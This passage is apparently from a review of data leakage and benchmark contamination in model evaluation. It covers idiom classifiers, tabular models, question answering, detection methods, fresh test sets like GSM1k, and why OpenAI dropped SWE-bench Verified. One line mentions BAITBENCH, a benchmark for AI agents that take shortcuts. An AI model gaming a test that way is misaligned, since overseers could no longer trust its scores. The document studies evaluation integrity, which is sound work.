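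The same issue affects MAGPIE, a collection of more than 56,000 English examples of possible idioms. Zeng and Bhat (2023), in *Unified Representation for Non-compositional and Compositional Expressions*, used its official random split and note that every idiom in their test data also occurs in training. An earlier comparison of systems on MAGPIE used both a random split and one that puts each idiom in either training or test, but not both. The system with the best F1 under the random split fell from 95.5 to 86.3 when the test idioms were new. The F1 from always answering "idiomatic" also fell, from 86.7 to 82.7, because the second test set had fewer idiomatic examples. The system's lead over this baseline shrank from about 9 points to under 4.

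The drop was larger when a system also had to mark which words formed the idiom. The same system got 86.8% of sentences completely right under the random split and 61.4% with new idioms. The score of a system designed to handle new idioms fell less, from 87.5% to 70.5%. These scores are somewhat too high because each comes from the point in training that scored best on the test set.

How a trained classifier compares with a general language model also depends on whether the classifier saw the test idioms in training. *Sign of the Times* (Phelps, Pickard and colleagues, 2024) tested several language models on idiom classification without training them for the task. GPT-4 scored 0.636 on the competition's test set, close to the baseline's 0.654 with new expressions but far below its 0.865 with known ones. On MAGPIE, the paper compares GPT-4's 0.896 with 0.955 for the best trained system, which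 had seen the test idioms in training. The size of this gap is also unclear, because the 0.955 is an F1 for the idiomatic label only, while GPT-4's score is an average over both labels.

### Why inflation varies

A simple formula helps to explain these differences:

inflation ≈ share of test rows with a seen item × (accuracy when the item is seen − accuracy on the same items when they are new)

For word-based nearest neighbour on the California data, 58.2% of test rows were seen in training and leakage inflated the score by 8.6 points, so having seen an item added about 15 points to accuracy on it. The same calculation gives about 6 points for DistilBERT and about 2 for the centroid method.

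Repetition determines the share of seen rows. That share was about 60% in both of Gupta's datasets, so it can't explain the differences between models or between the two states.

Label consistency limits how much a classifier can gain from remembering an item. California's accuracy ceiling is 20.6 points below 100%. Repeated items, which are about 63% of the rows, account for the whole shortfall, because a text that appears only once can't have conflicting labels. Perfect memory of the repeated items would therefore give only about 67% accuracy on them. In Washington it would give at least 97%, and nearest neighbour comes close, with 95.9% on seen rows.

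This should make inflation much higher in Washington, but nearest neighbour has about the same inflation in both states. Washington's full product titles also make new items easier to classify, so a classifier gains less from having already seen them. Inflation is highest when labels are consistent and the text is otherwise little help in predicting them, as with the invented companies whose labels depend on a coin toss.

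**Model capacity** affects how much of the possible gain from leakage a model gets. Roth tested this by copying test rows into the training data of up to 2,047 tabular binary-classification datasets. The table shows the average rise in AUC divided by its standard deviation across datasets, at three duplication rates.

| Algorithm | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
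| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost, many small decision trees built in sequence | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest, an average of many decision trees | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Single decision tree with no size limit | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

These figures show how consistent the effect is across datasets, so a small rise can produce a high figure if it occurs in nearly all of them. At 10% duplication, Roth reports a typical AUC rise of 0.013 to 0.026 for high-capacity models. The difference between algorithms also grows with more duplication. The decision tree's rise exceeded that of logistic regression by 0.011 at 5% duplication and by 0.064 at 30%.

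An unlimited decision tree can keep splitting until it fits every training row, and nearest neighbours stores the rows. Logistic regression has only one weight per column, so it can't store individual rows. This matches the high inflation of nearest neighbours in Gupta's results. Naive Bayes doesn't seem to follow this pattern, because it has the lowest values in Roth's table but had higher inflation than DistilBERT on the California data.

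The likely reason is that an algorithm's capacity depends on the data. Roth's datasets have a median of 18 columns. With two labels, naive Bayes stores a mean and a spread for each column and label, or 72 numbers. On the California data, naive Bayes used up to 30,000 words and word pairs to choose among 11,509 codes, so it could store up to 345 million values, about five times as many as DistilBERT has parameters. If an unusual product name always occurs with the same code, the values stored for that name work much like an entry in a lookup table.

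**The amount of training data** probably matters too. In another of Roth's experiments, copying rows of the rarer label raised AUC by 0.247 with 50 rows of data, but by only 0.069 with 2,000. With more data, a model can learn more of the real task and gains less from the copies. The paper is inconsistent about whether these copies could end up in both the training and test sets, so the result may not apply directly to leakage between them.

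There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to text. Roth's duplication experiments included no neural networks, and an exact copy of a row is a simpler leak than a phrase that recurs in different sentences. Only one experiment used a group split, on a single dataset of advertisement clicks. In it, a random split raised AUC by about 0.01 compared with keeping each advertisement's rows together. Roth also develops software to prevent leakage, though the experiments used scikit-learn.

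The inflation also depends on how much overlap the group split removes. HypeNET's F1 fell by 20 points under a split that allowed no shared words, while Gupta's split by text still left near-duplicates and shared brand names on both sides.

### Counts of affected papers

According to Roth, Kapoor and Narayanan identified 294 papers in 17 scientific fields in which leakage had undermined the results, and by mid-2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

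The list shows that the problem is widespread, but not what share of papers have it, because nobody knows how many unlisted papers have the same fault. It also combines many kinds of leakage, so the total doesn't show how often repeated text was the cause. Each paper counts once, whether leakage added one point to its score or twenty.

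## Leakage in language-model evaluation

A group split separates only the labelled examples. Most language models have already been pretrained on much more text, up to 15 trillion word pieces for one of Meta's Llama 3 models. A phrase can therefore be missing from the labelled training set but present in the pretraining text. Work on question answering shows how overlap with the training set differs from overlap with the pretraining text.

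### Repeated questions and repeated answers

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three datasets of factual questions with short answers. All three were split randomly and had no exact duplicate questions. The researchers used a program to find test answers that also occurred in training. To find repeated questions, annotators took 1,000 test questions from each dataset and compared each question with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers.

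| Dataset | Test questions | Answer also in training | Question also in training, usually reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 2,032 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

In a sample of 100 repeated questions, 81 differed from the training version by only a word or two, as in "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

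Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems on each part of the test. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. FiD looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers, while T5-11B and BART answer only from what they learned in training. The nearest-neighbour program finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
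|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART does no better overall than a program that can only copy, because most of its points come from repeated questions. Multiplying each part's score by its share of the test shows that repeated questions contribute about 22 of BART's 26.5 points, compared with 23 of FiD's 51.4. Lost memorisation explains only part of FiD's fall to 34.5 on new questions with new answers. Common answers such as countries are rare in that part of the test, so its questions are probably harder, like the novel rows in Gupta's purchase data.

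T5-11B answered 9.4% of those questions correctly without looking anything up. A few of the questions it got right may have matched validation questions, which its developers had also used for training, but most of the answers must have come from pretraining. Splitting the labelled questions differently would not have removed that knowledge.

### Four routes into the model

Contamination means that a benchmark's items, or close variants of them, are in the model's training data. A model can legitimately learn the answer to a quiz question from other text, for example by learning from an encyclopedia that Norwich is on the River Wensum. This distinction is easy to draw for a quiz question but harder for a repeated phrase, because ordinary pretraining text is full of phrases that a test may treat as new.

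Idioms show how much this familiarity could matter. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on picking an idiom's meaning from five options. The researchers counted an idiom as memorised if the model could supply its last word, such as "lining" after "every cloud has a silver". Across six languages, accuracy was 3.8 to 15.8 points higher on memorised idioms. This is only a correlation, since common idioms are both easier to complete and more likely to appear with an explanation in the training data. Still, holding an idiom out of the labelled data doesn't make it new to a model that has already memorised it.

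Leakage can also occur during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to particular tasks. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 13,735 examples, made up of 10,000 clean ones and three copies of every item from six benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3%, against 42.5% for the clean one. A third version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so a contaminated model can still score lower than one trained on much more clean data.

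Examples in the prompt can also cause leakage. Phelps and colleagues gave models labelled uses of the same idioms the models had to classify, with no further training. The F1 of Flan-T5-XXL rose from 0.514 to 0.805. The smallest Flan-T5, with 80 million parameters, rose from 0.333 to 0.821, the best result of any model they tried. The researchers suspect this small model had learned to give each expression a single label, like the lookup table. GPT-3.5 got slightly worse with examples, so models differ in how much they use them. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the claim being tested. The test is fair for a user who will have labelled examples of every idiom.

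Finally, information can leak through the scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that take shortcuts, lists repeated queries to the same held-out test as a separate mechanism from overlap in the data. Suppose 100 models each have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent mistakes on a public test of 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 points. On average, the highest score would be about 2.5 standard errors above 70%, or around 73.6%, even though that model is no better than the rest. Real models tend to miss the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. Searching the training data can't detect this kind of leakage, because it can happen even when the data contains no test items.

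### Searching the training data

When the training data are available, evaluators usually check them for long runs of text that also appear in the test. A program cuts each test item into overlapping sequences of words and searches for each sequence in the training data. OpenAI used sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

Searching for shared word sequences finds copies quickly but misses paraphrases. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school mathematics problem that begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". The reworded version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and a search for ten-word sequences doesn't match the two. The same search can also wrongly flag multiple-choice questions as copies, because unrelated questions often share a block of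 options such as "True, True" and "False, False".

To see whether missed paraphrases matter, Yang and colleagues had language models reword whole test sets and then trained other models on the results:

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on reworded test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
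| HumanEval, programming | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

These are worst cases because the models trained on a version of every test item, and for MMLU they went through the set 16 times. The experiment shows how far a score can rise while a word-sequence search finds nothing, but it doesn't measure how much leakage has raised published scores.

Searching by meaning finds more. A program turns each text into an embedding and flags pairs whose embeddings are close. The difficulty is choosing how close. Two different algebra questions can be as similar as a sociology question and its paraphrase, so no single threshold suits both subjects. Yang and colleagues therefore use the embeddings only to make a shortlist:

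1. For each test item, find the few training items with the most similar embeddings.
2. Ask a strong language model whether any of them is a reworded version of the test item.
3. Remove the ones it flags from the training data.

They tested the methods on MMLU with 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs per subject. The scores are F1.

| Method | Algebra, reworded | US history, reworded | US history, translated into Chinese |
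|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word sequences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Shortlist and language model | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The two-step method still misses any paraphrase that doesn't reach the shortlist. It also needs a definition of a paraphrase. One problem in GSM8K's test set is about Emil, who is 19 and will be half his father's age when he turns 24. The training set has the same puzzle about Diane, who is 16 and will be half Alex's age when she turns 30. Yang and colleagues leave open whether that is contamination. The overlap may be harmless in a test of arithmetic, but the training example gives away the method if the test is meant to show whether a model can work out an unfamiliar problem.

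"Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples" reports reworded versions of 14 of HumanEval's 164 problems in a 16-gigabyte sample of RedPajama, a public pretraining collection. It reports 21 in CodeAlpaca, which has only 20,000 training examples, all written by an OpenAI model. This overlap can occur without deliberate copying, because a model asked for programming exercises tends to produce the standard ones.

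In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data are public. They covered all of its fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining text, looking for what they call semantic duplicates, training items that teach a model enough to solve a particular test item. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

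They ran several developers' published filters on these duplicates, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed 10.9% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP. The definition of a duplicate is broad and includes more general exercises that need the same algorithm, which filters that look for copies aren't designed to catch. But exact copies also got through. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, until its developers corrected the error.

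Some developers now combine these methods. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items by exact matching, near-duplicate search and comparison of meaning. That is about five million pairs, few enough for a program to compare. Such a check covers only the new tasks, so it can't rule out contamination in a model's earlier training data.

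### 753 rows out of 753

Tables are especially hard to search because copies of the same data often have different column names. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) examines Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 trained on about four million web tables. Given a few labelled rows as text, the model predicts the missing value in another row.

One test dataset records whether 753 women were in paid work, and all 753 rows, including the answers, were in Tabula-8B's training data. One column was named "k618" in the training copy and "kids618" in the test. Tabula-8B got 99.6% of the test right, compared with about 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Gorla and Puduppully didn't retrain it without the 753 rows, so its score without them is unknown, but the 99.6% can't be evidence that it works on new data.

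Another dataset's task is to predict the weekday of an exercise session from its date and other details. None of the session records turned up in the training data, so a search for copied rows would have found nothing. But 844 records in unrelated tables contained both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday". A model that has memorized that pair can answer correctly without calendar arithmetic. This is the same problem as a repeated phrase with one label, except that the repetition is in the pretraining text instead of the labelled data.

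Gorla and Puduppully found some form of leakage in eight of the ten datasets on which Tabula-8B scored highest. They chose those ten because of the high scores, so eight in ten isn't an estimate of the leakage rate across all 165 datasets in their study. They searched only for particular names, numbers and column headings, so they could confirm that a dataset was in the training data but couldn't rule it out.

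### Practising for the test

A model can also score higher because it was trained on the kind of question a benchmark contains, even if it has seen none of the benchmark's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues named this "training on the test task" in 2024. It doesn't fit the definition of contamination, and whether the higher score is misleading depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

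In some of the tabular study's datasets, for example, the model has to say which quarter of the range a number falls in. Averaged over 26 such datasets, Tabula-8B beat the most common answer by 34.0 points. A version of Llama 3 trained to follow general instructions, but not trained on tables, beat it by 5.6 points. After training on 10,000 examples in the same format from 20 other datasets, the Llama 3 model beat the most common answer by 25.8 points, closing about 71% of the gap with Tabula-8B.

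Some of that practice may have taught a shortcut instead of a format. Many of these datasets ask for a stock's closing price and supply its adjusted closing price, which is usually the same number, so copying it usually gives the right answer. On the 14 datasets that weren't about financial prices, the two models did about equally well, scoring 6.7 and 6.5 points higher than always guessing the most common answer would.

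Spiesberger and colleagues ran a more controlled test of how exposure to benchmark items affects scores. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. Before this training, Olmo 3 scored 66.0% on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and 46.4% on MBPP.

| Extra training data | MuSR, trained half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half |
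|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts that aren't duplicates | – | 68.6 | – | 48.8 |

On MuSR, contamination raised scores on both seen and novel items by over 20 points, so someone who compared only those two scores would find no difference and wrongly conclude that contamination had no effect. Exact copies of MBPP items act more like the lookup table, raising scores mainly on the copied items.

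It is harder to tell what the model learned. Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR result "shallow generalization", because the score on a related set of detective stories stayed at 28%. But Olmo 3 started close to chance on those stories, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement. The training examples also included solutions written by a much stronger model, which could have taught Olmo 3 a better way to approach such problems. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like an ordinary improvement in programming. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates gave almost no benefit, and one version lowered the score.

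They also tried a lower dose, mixing 500 duplicates of MuSR items into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, all three models were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the MuSR half without duplicates than after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

The paper calls this dose realistic because each item had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, about the rate it estimates for MBPP. But MuSR had no duplicates in Olmo 3's data, and simple Python exercises like MBPP's are probably among the most repeated texts in any collection. The result is a fair estimate for a benchmark as common as MBPP and probably too high for an unusual one.

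### How contamination fades

The effect of a leaked test item depends on what the model is trained on afterwards. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training text 4, 12 or up to 144 times. They held out 10,000 other questions for comparison and removed near-duplicates, which they found in every benchmark.

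The amount of training text matters, so they measured it against the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 word pieces (tokens) for each of a model's parameters. These are the accuracies of models trained on exactly that amount:

| Parameters | Questions left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

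Four copies of the questions added 6 points to the smaller model's score and over 15 to the larger model's. The effect shrinks with more training text. For the smaller model, 12 copies added 18 points when it trained on twice the recommended amount of text, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the recommended amount. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only early in training. After the model had trained on clean text amounting to five times the recommended total, even 144 copies no longer made a difference.

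The same happened in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Adding four copies of several benchmarks to its training data raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had fallen by 87%, to about 2 points. Many recent models train on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, so a few copies in early pretraining text may have no effect on their final scores.

This is less reassuring for fine-tuning data, which has little training after it. The effect of copies also lasts longer when they are spread throughout training than when they appear in one stretch. Bordt and colleagues inserted only exact copies, so their results don't show whether the gains from paraphrases fade as quickly. A model might forget the wording of one question long before it forgets a method learned from thousands of similar exercises.

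### Writing a fresh test

An evaluator who can't see the training data can write new questions of the same kind and compare a model's scores on the old and new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K with GSM1k, a new test of 1,205 problems.

The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard, and most of the effort went into this:

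1. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps. They used no language models.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer. If their answer differed, the researchers discarded the problem. After this and a quality audit, 1,375 of 2,108 problems remained.
3. The researchers then dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.
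4. They asked people to pick the new problem out of a set of five. People managed this 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.
5. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new test was no harder.
6. Two models trained only on text from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. A gap of a point or two for a single model could be due to chance, because with 1,205 problems the 95% margin of error around a score of 80% is more than 2 points.

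Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems, a sign of memorisation, also tended to have larger drops, although this accounted for only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36). Some of the rest may be due to selection, where developers keep whichever version of a model scores best. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems, which is consistent with this explanation.

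Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop didn't mean that a model couldn't do arithmetic. A model whose score didn't drop may still have seen GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues think that the strongest models probably had seen some of it but could solve such problems anyway. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

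A matched test cannot detect whether a model has practised the benchmark's style of problem. A model that has practised thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K will do better on both GSM8K and the matched test, so the gap between its scores will stay small. In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, the half of the benchmark left out of training was as close a match as anyone could write, and scores on it rose just as much as scores on the other half. A matched test therefore measures the model's advantage on particular items. Detecting practice requires a test of the same skill in a different style, on which the model already scores well above chance.

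### Dated items and private tests

An easier way to get new items is to use ones that didn't exist when training ended, as Wu and colleagues did with earnings calls. Yang and colleagues suggest using weekly programming competitions. The relevant date is the end of all training, including fine-tuning, but developers may state it only for the pretraining text. New items can also repeat old ideas. Three quarters of the Codeforces problems had a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's data, so a newly published problem may well have one in existing training data. A model may also do worse on recent problems because they are harder, so comparing its scores on old and recent problems requires the same difficulty checks as GSM1k.

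Once new test items are public, they can end up in training data. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private for this reason, and committed to releasing it by June 2025 or once open models reached 95% on it. But to test a company's model, they had to send the problems to the company's servers. They thought companies don't usually train on such data, but in case they were wrong, they held back a few finished problems that no model had received. Outsiders also can't check a private test for mistakes.

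### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Mistakes in a benchmark can matter as much as contamination, as SWE-bench Verified shows. It consists of 500 real bugs from public Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after software engineers checked the problems, and companies used it widely to compare models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two separate reasons for abandoning it.

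OpenAI audited 138 coding problems that one of its models, o3, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the bug report doesn't mention. In 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had requested. The other 5.1% had various faults. These faults make scores too low, because a correct fix can fail the tests.

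The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, but that is still about 82 of the 500. If no model could pass those without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so little room remained for real improvement.

The other reason is contamination, which makes scores too high. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem, to see what they could recall. All three reproduced details of some problems or their official fixes. Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change to a line of code when given only a problem's identifier.

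The two faults also interact, because a test that demands a function name the bug report doesn't mention is almost impossible to pass by skill but easy for a model that has memorized the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the bug report omitted, and gave the approximate software version that introduced it.

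OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. The evidence shows that models were exposed to it and that this helped them on some problems, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points exposure added to any score. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder cases of exposure using the same questioning. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

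### An overlap that hardly changed the score

Overlap doesn't always inflate a score much. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check autoformalisation, the translation of a problem from ordinary language into formal logic. The model reads a problem and a proposed translation and estimates whether the translation matches a reference version. Its test set has 950 translations of 197 problems.

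When the researchers compared the text of the test and training sets, they found that 298 of the 950 test rows used a problem that also appeared in training under another identifier. Their first check had suggested a clean split because the two sets shared no identifiers. As with Bayizere's "families", they had first checked the wrong item.

The checker's AUROC was 0.961 on all 950 rows and 0.955 on the 652 without this overlap. The difference is small, probably because the repeated problems didn't reveal the label. A problem has about five proposed translations on average, and whether each one is right depends on the translation, so remembering the problem gives little help in predicting the label.

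Singh and colleagues removed rows from the test set but didn't retrain the checker, so they compared different test rows, not two splits. Their search also compared normalised text, which would miss a reworded problem. Even so, a reader who saw only that 31% of the test set overlapped might have dismissed a result that barely depended on the overlap.

### When the training data are secret

Most of the evidence above comes from models with public training data or from contamination that researchers added themselves. Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading commercial models, though developers sometimes publish results from their own searches. Meta estimated that contamination might have added up to 8 points to Llama 3's score on one benchmark and 14 on another, while OpenAI concluded that it had very little effect on GPT-4's results. Such estimates have mostly relied on matching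 sequences of words or characters, so they miss paraphrases, and nobody outside the company can repeat them.

Asking a model about a test item can reveal leakage but can't rule it out. If the model can recite an unpublished detail of the official answer, its training data almost certainly included the item or a discussion of it. Training on a paraphrase is harder to detect, because it may help the model solve the problem without enabling it to recite the original. A high score doesn't prove leakage, since a good model should get one.

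A good score on new, unpublished test items shows that a model can solve items of that kind. It can't establish whether the model trained on an older benchmark, but someone choosing a model usually doesn't need to know that. A lead of a few points on an old public benchmark is much weaker evidence of ability, because the leading model may have had more exposure to the benchmark.

Developers can also measure the effect of their own training without knowing what the model saw earlier. Spiesberger and colleagues couldn't inspect the pretraining data of the Qwen models, so they started a clean and a contaminated version from the same model and compared them. Earlier exposure affected both versions, so the difference came from the data the researchers had added. A team that fine-tunes a commercial model can do the same by keeping some items out of its training data and testing the model on them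 before and after fine-tuning. The improvement is a fair estimate of what fine-tuning added on those items, even if both scores are too high.

When a classifier is built on a language model whose pretraining data are undisclosed, the labelled data still need a group split, because overlap between training and test examples adds to any leakage from pretraining. The test examples should come from text that has never been public, such as a clinic's own messages, and ideally from text written after the model's release. Their phrases may still appear in the pretraining data, so the score is fair only if the classifier will be used on text whose phrases are equally common in that data.
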